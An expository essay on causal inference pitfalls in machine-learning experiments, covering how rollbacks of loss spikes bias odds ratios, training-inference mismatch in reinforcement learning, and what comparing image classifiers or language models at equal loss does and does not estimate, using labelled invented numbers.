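Discarding spikes does not always bias an odds ratio. Kenah (2021), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, gives two conditions, either of which is enough to prevent selection bias. The cohort condition requires that, among observations with the same exposure, whether one stays in the data doesn't depend on the outcome. Rollbacks violate this condition because they respond to spikes. The case-control condition allows selection to depend on the outcome, but not on the exposure among observations with the same outcome. This condition preserves the odds ratio, and medical studies that compare patients who have a disease with healthy people rely on it.

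Take 200 invented spikes, 100 after a high gradient norm and 100 after a normal one. Of the first group 60 are severe, and of the second 20 are. The odds of a severe spike are 60 to 40 in the first group and 20 to 80 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 6. The table shows what remains under different rules for discarding spikes. (All rates are invented.)

| Share of spikes kept | After high norm: severe, mild | After normal norm: severe, mild | Odds ratio |
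|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60, 40 | 20, 80 | 6 |
| 10% of severe, 90% of mild | 6, 36 | 2, 72 | 6 |
| Severe: 5% after high norm, 20% after normal norm. Mild: 90% | 3, 36 | 4, 72 | 1.5 |
| Severe: 10%. Mild: 60% after high norm, 90% after normal norm | 6, 24 | 2, 72 | 9 |

In the second row, rollbacks erase 90% of severe spikes, but the odds ratio stays at 6. The case-control condition holds because the gradient norm doesn't affect whether a spike of a given severity survives. Other measures do change. For example, a severe spike was originally three times as likely after a high norm, but among the spikes that remain it is more than five times as likely.

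In the third row, severe spikes are less likely to survive after a high norm, which cuts the odds ratio by three quarters. The last row has the opposite error. Its rule for severe spikes is the same as in the second row, but fewer mild spikes survive after a high norm, which raises the odds ratio to 9. The outcome in the developers' regression is whether a spike begins, not whether it is severe, but the same arithmetic applies with "spike" in place of "severe" and "no spike" in place of "mild".

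Automatic restarts come closest to the second row. The monitor uses only the loss, so it treats two spikes with identical loss curves the same way, whatever their gradient norms. But an analyst who sorts spikes into "severe" and "mild" groups together spikes with different loss curves. If severe spikes last longer after a high norm than after a low one, the monitor will discard more of those that follow a high norm, as in the third row. She can avoid this by defining a severe spike as one that would trigger the restart test.

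A restart also erases whatever came between the checkpoint and the spike. If a mild spike occurs 40 steps after a checkpoint and a severe one occurs 200 steps after it, the run goes back to the checkpoint and loses both. If unstable stretches have high gradient norms and several spikes each, mild spikes after a high norm will disappear more often than other mild spikes, as in the last row. Deep rollbacks erase far more, and the deepest one for this model went back 4,217 steps.

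Manual rollbacks are harder to model. The developers count 40 rollbacks for the largest model, 29 in phase 1 and 11 in phase 2, and a spike preceded 35 of them. When the monitor keeps resuming from the same checkpoint, engineers decide how far to go back, but the developers don't say what the engineers look at. If an engineer picks an older checkpoint because the gradient norm is high, the norm directly affects which steps survive, and the case-control condition fails.

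The similar odds ratios in the two phases, 1.9 and 1.8, are weak evidence against a large distortion. If the regression used only the accepted trajectory, it left out 69% of the episodes in phase 1 and 35% in phase 2, and a strong selection effect would probably have made the two estimates differ more. But the data mixture also changed between the phases, so two different errors could have produced similar estimates by coincidence. Fitting the regression once to the accepted trajectory and once to all executed steps would be a better check.

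Some training systems avoid this kind of selection. The one in *Every FLOP Counts* skips updates during a spike instead of rewinding the run, so the spike stays in the log. If the spike persists, the system also lowers the learning rate. Such a log contains every spike, but an analyst must account for the fact that the learning rate is sometimes an effect of earlier loss.

### Instability in reinforcement learning

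Reinforcement learning offers a second test of the gradient norm as a warning. In this stage of training, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and the model learns to produce more high-scoring answers. For speed, one program usually generates the answers and another computes the gradients. Both should assign the same probability to any given token, but small numerical differences create a mismatch, which can grow during training.

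In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation, across tokens, of the ratio between the two programs' probabilities. In their unstable runs, the mismatch became visibly abnormal early on, before the gradient norm and the entropy (a measure of how varied the model's output is) did. They recommend using the mismatch as an early warning and suggest that its growth triggers the other anomalies.

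Gradient norm can serve as a warning if it rises before a spike, although a comparison with healthy runs would still have to show how many false alarms it gives. The timing alone doesn't show that gradient norm causes the spike, because one effect of a hidden state can become visible before another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instability starts raising two metrics at the same moment, each by 1% of its normal level per step. If the standard deviation is normally 2% for the first metric and 20% for the second, the first will be two standard deviations above normal after 4 steps and the second after 40. The first metric would lead by 36 steps without having any effect on the second.

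Dong and colleagues also ran experiments, which are better evidence of causation than the order of the curves. Starting from a stable training method, they changed the weight that the training objective gave to tokens with a probability below 0.1. Raising the weight by as little as 20% made the mismatch grow, and larger increases made it grow faster. Setting the weight to zero also made the mismatch grow, but random changes to token weights, with no bias towards any kind of token, did not. Biased weighting is therefore a cause of the mismatch. But the evidence that the mismatch rises before the gradient norm comes from these same runs, where the biased weighting could have affected both metrics, so the experiment doesn't show that the mismatch raised the gradient norm.

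*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests the effect of the mismatch with a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. With an ordinary generation program, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward began to fall after step 280 and dropped from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching program, the reward kept improving and reached 0.753, so the mismatch contributed to the collapse. In a smaller model trained with a different algorithm, the reward fell from about 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps before any spike in the gradient norm became visible, too late for the spike to serve as a warning.

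The mismatch doesn't always grow before a collapse either. In the runs that *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes, it began to grow at about step 300, when accuracy on held-out problems also collapsed. The paper treats the mismatch as a problem of optimization and proposes lowering the learning rate during training to control it. This is compatible with the experiment on matched programs if instability and mismatch reinforce each other, in the kind of feedback loop that Dong and colleagues describe. They found that returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent the collapse. In such a loop, each variable affects the other at later steps, so holding the mismatch fixed may block part of the effect an analyst is trying to measure.

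The K2-Horizon work includes no comparable test of the gradient norm in pretraining. Researchers could run one by multiplying all gradients by a random factor on randomly chosen steps and comparing how often spikes follow. They would apply the factor after clipping, so that clipping doesn't undo it. The factor would not depend on the hidden state, the spike history or the batch, so the comparison would need no control variables. It would still have to include every branch of the run, because leaving out spikes erased by a restart would reintroduce selection bias.

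## Training image classifiers to the same loss before comparing them

An experimenter can hold the loss fixed before the analysis by training every network until it reaches the same loss. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, using thousands of image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. They wanted to know which measurable properties of a trained network explain its generalization gap, the difference between its error on new images and its error on the training images. Their stopping rule removed one source of misleading correlations, but made the length of training depend on the settings they were comparing. The study is of interest now mainly because later researchers reused its design, including the stopping rule.

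### A grid of 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. Each had three values, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained one network for each combination on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With five repeats and another round on photographs of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total.

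They computed about 40 complexity measures for every network, such as the number of parameters and the norm of the weights. Theory or earlier experiments suggest that these measures should be larger when the gap is larger. Training stopped when the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, reached 0.01. Fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach this loss, and the researchers discarded them.

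They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the gap, which is the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A score of 0.5 means that the measure ranks three in four pairs correctly. Because a measure can score well just by tracking one influential hyperparameter, they also computed an averaged rank correlation, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and then averages over the seven hyperparameters. For example, a made-up measure that recorded a network's depth and was otherwise random would have an overall rank correlation of 0.362 but an averaged one of only 0.11.

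The stopping rule had a similar purpose. If all networks train for the same number of steps, some learn faster and fit the training images more closely. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the training loss alone can then predict the gap very well, so any measure that tracked the loss would also seem to predict it. They based the rule on the loss rather than the training error because the error is noisier and no longer distinguishes networks once it reaches zero.

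The rule did not equalize the loss exactly. Repeatedly evaluating the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so the rule used an estimate from 100 random batches, and the final losses scattered around 0.01. Even these small differences had an average rank correlation of 0.147 with the gap. That average combines larger correlations of opposite sign, including 0.440 among networks that differed only in batch size and −0.402 among those that differed only in dropout.

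### The loss has two roles

Whether the loss should be held fixed depends on which arrow the experimenter is asking about. Let "loss" stand here for how closely the weights fit the training images. A causal graph of the experiment, without the stopping rule, is:

- hyperparameters → loss ← training time
- loss → complexity measure
- loss → gap
- hyperparameters and training time → complexity measure
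- hyperparameters and training time → gap

The loss is a confounder of the relation between a complexity measure and the generalization gap, which is a good reason to hold it fixed. But it is a mediator of a hyperparameter's effect on the gap, because a higher learning rate acts partly by fitting the data faster. The loss is also a collider between hyperparameters and training time.

The stopping rule makes the loss a constant and adds an arrow from the hyperparameters to training time in the causal graph. If a higher learning rate reaches the target in half as many steps, comparing learning rates at equal loss also compares long and short training. The schedule adds another difference, because Jiang and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 10 at steps 60,000 and 90,000. A network that reached the target before step 60,000 trained at its initial rate throughout, while one that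 needed 100,000 steps finished at a hundredth of its initial rate.

A linear example shows what each kind of comparison measures. Suppose that raising the learning rate by one unit lowers the loss by one unit, and that training for one unit longer does the same. Let c be the direct effect of the learning rate on the gap, t the effect of longer training, and l the effect of a higher loss. At equal steps, a higher learning rate changes the gap by c − l, because it also lowers the loss. At equal loss it changes the gap by c − t, because it also shortens training. (All values in the table are invented for illustration.)

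| What affects the gap | c | t | l | Effect of learning rate at equal steps | Effect of learning rate at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the learning rate | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Only the length of training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the closeness of fit | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| All of these | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

In the second row, the learning rate affects the gap only through the stopping rule, yet it seems to help when models are compared at equal loss. In the third row, comparing at equal loss gives the correct direct effect, while comparing at equal steps does not. An experimenter can't change only the learning rate while holding both loss and training time fixed, because in this example the learning rate and training time together determine the loss.

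Comparing networks at equal loss makes sense when they will be trained to a fixed loss in practice. If an engineer always trains to a target loss, changing the learning rate also changes the training time, and her estimate of the learning rate's effect should include that change. Equal loss also suits tests of generalization theory. Typical results bound the test error by the training error plus a term that grows with a complexity measure, so a natural test is whether the measure correctly ranks networks by test error when they fit the training data equally well. But if an engineer has a fixed budget of steps and wants to know how a higher learning rate will affect test error, a comparison at equal loss doesn't estimate that effect.

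### Stopping at a loss or filtering by loss

Keeping only the finished networks whose loss ended near 0.01 adds a bias that stopping each network's training at that loss avoids, even though both procedures produce networks with the same loss.

In another invented example, we train 100 runs for 50,000 steps at each of two learning rates, one high and one low. Half of the runs at each rate start from lucky initial weights, which speed up learning and lower the final gap by one percentage point. Neither the learning rate nor the length of training affects the gap. At the low rate, only the lucky runs have reached a loss of 0.01 by step 50,000. At the high rate, the lucky runs are well below 0.01 by then, and only the unlucky ones are still near it. The filter therefore compares lucky runs at the low rate with unlucky runs at the high rate, and the high rate appears to widen the gap by one point.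 With the stopping rule, all 200 runs stay in the comparison, each stopping at its own time. Half of the runs at each rate are still lucky, so the estimated effect is zero.

Discarding the networks that never reached the target reintroduces the filter on a smaller scale. Under 5% of the networks were discarded, but the failures may not be spread evenly across hyperparameter settings. Each combination of values for three hyperparameters accounts for 81 of the 2,187 networks, or 3.7%, so the discarded runs could in principle include every network that combined the strongest dropout with the lowest learning rate and one particular optimizer.

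If only some of the runs with a difficult combination fail to reach the target loss, the remaining runs are unrepresentative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 networks share such a combination and half have an unfavorable start. At a fixed step, the networks with a favorable start have a gap of 8 points and the others have a gap of 12, so the average is 10. If 80% of the networks with an unfavorable start never reach the target loss, 50 networks with a favorable start and 10 with an unfavorable one remain, and their average gap is 8.7. The difficult combination then looks 1.3 points better than it is. An experimenter can't correct this by measuring the missing networks at the target loss, because they never reached it. She can include them only in a comparison at equal steps.

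The loss target also limited which settings the study could include. Jiang and colleagues left out data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, because they found that networks trained with it often could not reach a loss of 0.01 and that it consistently improved generalization. They used batch normalization in every network because it was crucial for reaching a low loss reliably. Neither choice biases comparisons within the grid, but the results apply only to networks that can fit their training images almost perfectly.

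### Measures that depend on when training stopped

The stopping rule affects some of the 40 measures more than others. The number of parameters is fixed, but the number of steps, the variance of the gradients and the sharpness of the solution depend on when training ends.

| Measure | Overall rank correlation with the gap | Averaged rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 |
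| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The reported CIFAR-10 results may accurately describe networks at equal loss, and no one seems to have shown that the stopping rule distorted them. But it is unclear whether they would hold under another rule.

The steps a network takes to reach a loss of 0.1 count toward its total training time. Networks that took longer to reach 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficulty early in training benefits generalization. But a network that starts slowly also trains for longer, unless it makes up the time between 0.1 and 0.01, so a benefit of long training would look like a benefit of a slow start. Counting in steps causes a separate problem for batch size, where the correlation was −0.664. A step with a batch of 32 uses a quarter as many images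 as a step with a batch of 128, so a small-batch network can take more steps without seeing more data.

A rerun could separate the effect of a slow start from that of long training fairly cleanly. The experimenter would train every network for the same number of steps, enough for nearly all of them to pass a loss of 0.01, and record when each passed 0.1. The measure would stay the same, and only the gap would be taken at a different point in training. If the correlation stayed near −0.26, the extra steps that the stopping rule gave to slow starters would not explain it.

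Gradient variance differs because it changes with the loss. As a classifier becomes more confident in the right answers, the gradients of individual examples shrink. The scatter of final losses around 0.01 could therefore contribute to the correlation of 0.311. This correlation is also less stable than most in the study. It averaged 0.252 over the five repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.031, and was only 0.059 on the photographs of house numbers.

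Magnitude-aware sharpness was the most successful of the measures that Jiang and colleagues highlight. To compute it, they searched for the largest fraction by which every weight could change, in the worst direction, before the training error exceeded 10%. A solution is sharp if a small fraction is enough to exceed that limit. On the averaged score, sharpness did better than the 0.487 scored by the true gap with random errors of two percentage points added.

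The paper has one check on how much the stopping point matters. In networks that stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, apparently the same measure, under another label, had an overall rank correlation of 0.361 and an averaged one of 0.256. That is a large drop for a measure whose overall correlation varied by only 0.003 between repeats. The drop isn't evidence of bias, though, because the networks within each set all trained to the same loss. It may come from how the measure works. A network that stops at a loss of 0.1 probably misclassifies some training images already, so a smaller change to its weights raises its error to 10%.

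For the gradient variance and the sharpness, an experimenter would rerun the training, save each network's weights when the loss reaches 0.01 and again at a fixed step, and compute the measures and the gap at both points. Similar correlations at both would mean that the stopping rule made little difference. Different correlations would mean that the measures' success depends on the rule, but they wouldn't show that training time was the cause, because networks saved at the same step differ in loss. At given settings, training longer also changes the fit, so the effects of training time and fit are hard to separate even by experiment.

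### Testing for an arrow from measure to gap

Jiang and colleagues knew that a correlation between a measure and the gap might come from the hyperparameters. A higher learning rate could lower both the sharpness and the gap even if sharpness had no effect on the gap. They looked for an arrow between measure and gap by adapting a method that Verma and Pearl published in 1991. The method deletes the arrow between two variables if holding some set of other variables fixed makes them independent.

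The test works on pairs of networks. For each pair, it records which network has the larger measure and which has the larger gap. It then groups the networks by their values of the chosen hyperparameters and calculates how much the first fact reduces uncertainty about the second within each group. Dividing this quantity, the conditional mutual information, by the initial uncertainty gives a score between 0, for no information, and 1. The test repeats the calculation for every choice of up to two hyperparameters and keeps the lowest score. If a measure's lowest score is zero, the test removes the arrow from that measure to the gap in the causal graph.

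The parameter count depends only on depth and width, so it carries no information once both are fixed, and its score is exactly zero. Magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.054, compared with 0.0004 or less for a random measure. For scale, the true gap scored 0.164 with random errors of two percentage points and 0.050 with errors of five points.

The test conditions on hyperparameters and not on loss, but the stopping rule had already fixed the loss in all the networks it examined. The path that the rule created is therefore present in the data:

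- complexity measure ← hyperparameters → training time → gap

Holding all seven hyperparameters fixed would block this path and every other path on which a hyperparameter is a common cause, but the test never holds more than two fixed. Jiang and colleagues say they set this limit to reduce computation, and note that fixing all seven would leave no variation to analyze.

Two variables can remain strongly correlated when five of their common causes are uncontrolled. Suppose, as an invented example, that a measure and the gap are each the sum of the same seven independent hyperparameters and its own noise, all with variance 1, and that neither affects the other. Their correlation is 7/8, or 0.88. With two hyperparameters held fixed it is 5/6, or 0.83, and with six held fixed it is still 1/2. It reaches zero only when all seven are fixed. A measure that has no effect on the gap can therefore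 still score clearly above zero in the published test. The averaged rank correlation controls for more, since it compares networks that share six of the seven settings, but the seventh can still be a common cause.

The five repeats offer a way around the limit, because networks from different repeats can share all seven hyperparameters and differ only in their random numbers. A researcher could test whether the sharper networks in each such group of five have larger gaps, then combine the results over the whole grid. The differences would be small and the estimates noisy, but the hyperparameters could not explain any correlation that remained. Training time would still vary slightly within each group, so fixed-length runs would be better here too.

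### Averages that hide failures

A year later, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) criticized the original study for averaging. It argues that a theory may predict the gap well on average but fail completely for some changes, and that such failures are the most informative results. Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on both image collections with different learning rates, depths, widths and training-set sizes. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, with ten networks trained for each setting, and counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap.

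Each of the 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, and measures based on norms best predicted the effect of the learning rate. None predicted the effect of width well, partly because width hardly mattered in these networks. Of 4,000 pairs of settings that differed in width, only 328 had a difference in gap larger than the noise. Dziugaite and colleagues removed the other pairs, whereas the original study had counted differences within the noise as real.

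The disagreements between the two studies are hard to attribute to any one cause. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that predicted it much better than chance on average. But most networks in the first study used dropout and none in the second did, and the ranges of the other settings also differed.

Requiring that a measure never fail may be too strict, and Dziugaite and colleagues concede that useful theories have limited scope. Their example is a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Among the boundaries that satisfy its constraints, the training method picks the one with the smallest weights, and a valid bound on the test error depends on the size of those weights. But multiplying the weights by ten after training leaves every prediction unchanged, so their size can't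 affect the error. Their size is a by-product of the data and the training method, and it predicts the error only as long as no one changes the weights directly. A complexity measure can be useful in the same way without a causal arrow to the generalization gap.

Dziugaite and colleagues kept the stopping rule, so none of this tests it. To match the earlier study, they trained every network to a fixed cross-entropy at which the training error was zero. The generalization gap therefore equaled the test error, but networks with different settings could again have trained for different lengths of time.

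### The prediction contest and a Simpson's paradox

A public contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference reused the conditional-independence test. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited participants to submit code that takes a trained network and its training images and returns a single number, which should be larger when the gap is larger. They ranked the entries by conditional mutual information given the hyperparameters. They trained the networks to nearly 100% training accuracy or to a fixed cross-entropy, "to remove a potential confounding factor". Calling the training accuracy or loss a confounder fits the graph for the relation between a submitted measure and the gap, but not for the effect of a hyperparameter on the gap.

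Martin and Mahoney (2021) analyzed about 150 of these networks in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, and their results suggest that training to a similar accuracy did not fully equalize the fit. The networks were grouped by depth, and settings such as dropout, weight decay and batch size varied within each group. In one group, the small remaining differences in training accuracy accounted for 83% of the variance in test accuracy, and the networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy. Regularization could explain this, since stronger dropout or weight decay can make the training images harder to fit while improving accuracy on new ones.

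Martin and Mahoney also found a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. One of their measures averages the logarithm of each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Theory suggests that this average should be smaller in networks that generalize better. Among the networks trained on house numbers, it fell as test accuracy rose when all depths were pooled, but generally rose with test accuracy among networks of equal depth.

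To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose three shallow networks have norms of 4, 5 and 6 and accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%, while three deep networks have norms of 1, 2 and 3 and accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92%. Higher norms go with higher accuracy among networks of the same depth, but with lower accuracy across all six, because the deep networks have both smaller norms and better accuracy.

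A second measure, Alpha, showed the opposite reversal. It describes the shape of the distribution of a layer's singular values (the factors by which the layer stretches its input in different directions), ignoring their overall scale. Smaller values of Alpha went with better networks within groups, as Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts, but with worse networks in the pooled data. Combining the two measures into one removed the paradox. The evidence for Alpha calls for some caution because Martin and Mahoney developed both the measure and the theory behind it, and introduced Alpha after a preliminary look at the same networks.

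Deciding which trend to believe requires the causal graph. An experimenter chooses a network's depth before training, so nothing that happens in the run can affect it. Depth is a common cause of the norm and the accuracy, and holding it fixed removes confounding without opening a noncausal path. To find out whether the norm tracks the effects of dropout or weight decay, one should therefore compare networks of the same depth. The same argument doesn't justify holding the loss fixed, because every hyperparameter affects the loss.

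The contest's score would not have revealed the reversal. Mutual information measures how well one ordering predicts another, whether they agree or are opposite, so a measure with the wrong sign can score as well as one with the right sign. Jiang and colleagues had already found an example in 2019. A complexity measure based on spectral norms had an overall rank correlation of −0.537 with the gap, although theory predicts a positive correlation. It scored 0.036 on the conditional-independence test, slightly higher than the final gradient variance, which had the expected sign and scored 0.033.

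## Comparing language models at equal loss

Language-model developers usually judge a training method by the loss it reaches, because models that predict text better also tend to score better on later tasks. Some researchers compare models with the same loss to check whether size, training method or flatness (how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly) still affects those scores. Here the loss is mainly a mediator, because a better method raises task scores largely by lowering the loss. If the loss and the score also have a hidden common cause, holding the loss fixed can even make a helpful method look harmful.

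### How a helpful method can look harmful

The causal graph for these comparisons is:

- training choice → loss → task score
- training choice → flatness → task score
- loss ← hidden cause → task score

"Loss" again stands for how well the weights predict text. The hidden cause could be a lucky set of initial weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new training method lowers the loss by 0.1, which raises the task score by one point. A lucky start also lowers the loss by 0.1, which raises the score by the same amount, and it adds another point independently of the loss.

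| Training method | Start | Loss | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Ordinary | 3.0 | 50 |
| Old | Lucky | 2.9 | 52 |
| New | Ordinary | 2.9 | 51 |
| New | Lucky | 2.8 | 53 |

The new method raises the score by one point from either start. But only two of these runs have the same loss, 2.9, and in that pair the old method scores one point higher. The old method needed a lucky start to reach that loss, and the lucky start also raised its score independently of the loss.

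The linear model gives the same reversal when the loss is noisy. Let X be the training choice, M the loss and Y the task score, with a = −1, b = −1, c = 0, u = −1, d = 1 and s = 1. The total effect, c + ab, is +1, but the effect at equal loss, c − adu/(u² + s²), is −0.5. The error is smaller than in the four runs because an old-method run can now have a low loss through noise as well as luck.

Other invented settings, all with a = b = −1 and s = 1, show why a result at equal loss is hard to interpret:

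| What affects the score | c | u | d | Total effect | Effect at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The loss, and luck that helps both | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| The loss, and luck that lowers the loss but hurts the score | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The loss and flatness | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The loss and flatness, and luck that helps both | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

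A difference of 0.5 can be a real effect through flatness or entirely collider bias. The bias would have this sign if, for example, the last batches of some runs happened to resemble the text used to measure the loss but not the task. Likewise, finding no difference can mean that the whole effect goes through the loss, or that a real effect and a bias cancel. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing why the losses are equal. If a method lowers the loss, something else must have offset that reduction in the runs with matching losses.

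### Models that have reached the minimum loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, avoided most of this problem by training models until their loss was close to the lowest possible value. The models learned to fill in missing words in artificial text. The researchers had generated this text from known probabilities, so they could calculate the minimum loss. They then tested how well a simple classifier could perform a task using a model's internal activations.

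One study tested whether a classifier could identify hidden grammatical symbols in artificial sentences from a language model's activations. It compared a normally trained transformer with 235 million parameters to one trained with an additional objective, meant to worsen performance on these tasks without changing the loss. It also gave the classifier the exact word probabilities instead of a model's activations.

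| Input to the classifier | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained model | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Model trained to do badly on the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Accuracy also depended on model size and length of training. At almost the same loss, larger models were 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points more accurate on text from three generators. Within single runs, accuracy kept rising after the loss leveled off.

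Collider bias is an unlikely explanation. All these models ended close to the minimum loss, so the researchers hardly had to select runs by their loss. Their comparison is therefore close to a total effect, and the loss difference of 0.002 can explain little of the difference in accuracy. Measured from the minimum of 3.196, the spoiled model had a 25% larger excess loss, 0.010 compared with 0.008. But the exact probabilities have no excess loss and gave the worst accuracy, so a lower loss alone doesn't bring a higher score. A larger uncertainty is how much two identical training runs would differ, because the error bars on the accuracy curve come from repeating the classifier five times, not the pretraining.

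The evidence for flatness is weaker. Liu and colleagues measured it by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. If a model at a minimum has n weights and they move a short distance ε in a random direction, the loss rises on average by about

ε² × trace / (2n)

so a smaller trace means a flatter region. The trace was 8.01 for the normally trained model and 19.34 for the spoiled one, which was 5.5 points less accurate on a third task. Among models of increasing size, it fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. But the researchers did not set the flatness. The additional objective may have raised the trace and lowered the accuracy separately, and the same goes for model size.

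They offered a theory of why training finds flat regions. Even a perfect model can't predict every word, so the gradients stay noisy at the minimum. This noise slowly pushes the weights through the set of equally good solutions towards those with a smaller trace. Their proof covers plain gradient descent with a vanishingly small learning rate, while the experiments used AdamW. To connect flatness to later tasks, they analyzed a one-layer transformer that fills in missing brackets. It can do this by counting brackets or by memorizing sequences with random features. The flattest solution counts brackets, which also solves the later task. Whether the same holds for real text is an open question.

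### Models of different sizes on one curve

Real language models usually finish training far above the minimum loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found hardly any effect of size at equal loss in that range. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and scored checkpoints on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. For each task, the three sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. Another 28 smaller models, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, mostly fell on the same curves. Each of these 28 models completed its own learning-rate schedule, so the agreement doesn't depend on using checkpoints from the middle of a run.

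In this study, smaller models reached the same loss as larger ones by training on more text. The comparison therefore estimates the direct effect of a larger model minus the direct effect of the smaller model's extra text, as with learning rate and training time in the image classifiers. A result of zero means that both direct effects are zero or that they are equal. Full mediation by the loss is more plausible, because equal nonzero effects would have to cancel on trivia questions, reading comprehension and math problems, in two languages and over a wide range of losses.

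The large differences in training length also reduce the bias from luck. In the reversed-sign example, luck and noise affect the loss equally, and the bias is −0.5. If the amount of text instead makes the loss vary ten times as much as luck does, and affects the score only through the loss, then s² is 100 and the bias shrinks to −0.01.

But the curves can't rule out small effects. For trivia questions, the linear correlation between loss and score was −0.994, which leaves about 1.2% of the variance unexplained. Most of the variance comes from models improving over training. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented number), the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. An effect as small as the 2.0 points in one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons would be easy to miss.

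Four harder tasks, made up of exam questions and math word problems, provide less evidence. Every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, so above that loss, models of different sizes have similar scores only because they are all at chance. The 28 smaller models stayed near chance, so only the three large runs are informative.

Du and colleagues also found one exception in published curves for the LLaMA models. Early in training, the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing distorted the early part of the curves. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if seeing more text directly improved scores.

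Du and colleagues reply to Liu and colleagues that results from near the minimum loss need not apply to models still far from it, and that they prompted their own models without further training. The two studies are also compatible because Du and colleagues varied model size and the amount of text but kept the architecture and training algorithm the same. They note that they didn't test changes to either. Their curve is evidence that loss mediates the effect of scale, but not that a model trained with a different optimizer, or with an objective designed to spoil later tasks, would fall on the same curve.

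### What shared data and seeds leave uncontrolled

One objection to the reversed-sign example is that hidden causes are rare in such experiments, because researchers choose the model size and training method themselves and often use the same data for every model. But choosing the size and method protects only estimates of the total effect, because matching models on loss still makes the method correlate with luck.

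Sharing the data and random seeds helps more, because luck that is the same in every run can't distort a comparison between runs. If this makes luck vary only a tenth as much, so that u = −0.1 and d = 0.1, the bias falls from −0.5 to −0.01, provided that the loss keeps its other noise. If that noise also shrinks tenfold, the regression still gives −0.5. In that case, though, hardly any runs with different methods would have the same loss, so the estimate would rest on extrapolation.

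Some hidden causes remain even then:

- The random seed sets the initial weights, but models of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so the same seed doesn't give them the same start. Even at one size, a start that is lucky at one learning rate may not be lucky at another.
- Researchers can keep the data order the same, but changing the batch size still changes which examples appear together in a batch.
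- The loss fluctuates during training, so taking the first checkpoint that reaches a target loss tends to catch a temporary dip.

Measuring loss and score on the same test examples adds another common cause of the two. A model that happens to do well on those examples gets a lower loss and a higher score, and a common cause that acted in these directions reversed the effect in the earlier example.

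### Flatness in fine-tuned models

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether flatness explains differences in quality between fine-tuned models with the same loss. They fine-tuned models on four tasks from paying customers, keeping the data and seeds fixed while varying the learning rate and batch size. For the flatness test they scored 224 runs, each starting from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 or Llama model. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Another language model graded the answers on 200 test examples per task.

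They estimated the Hessian trace from the average squared length of a gradient computed on words sampled from the model. The two are equal if the model's probabilities match the data. Otherwise, the estimate is approximate.

In each of the four combinations of starting model and fine-tuning method, runs with lower loss had better grades, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 (−1 means exactly opposite rankings). The trace correlated more weakly with the grades in all four groups, and in one group sharper models did better. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that flatness adds nothing reliable at matched loss.

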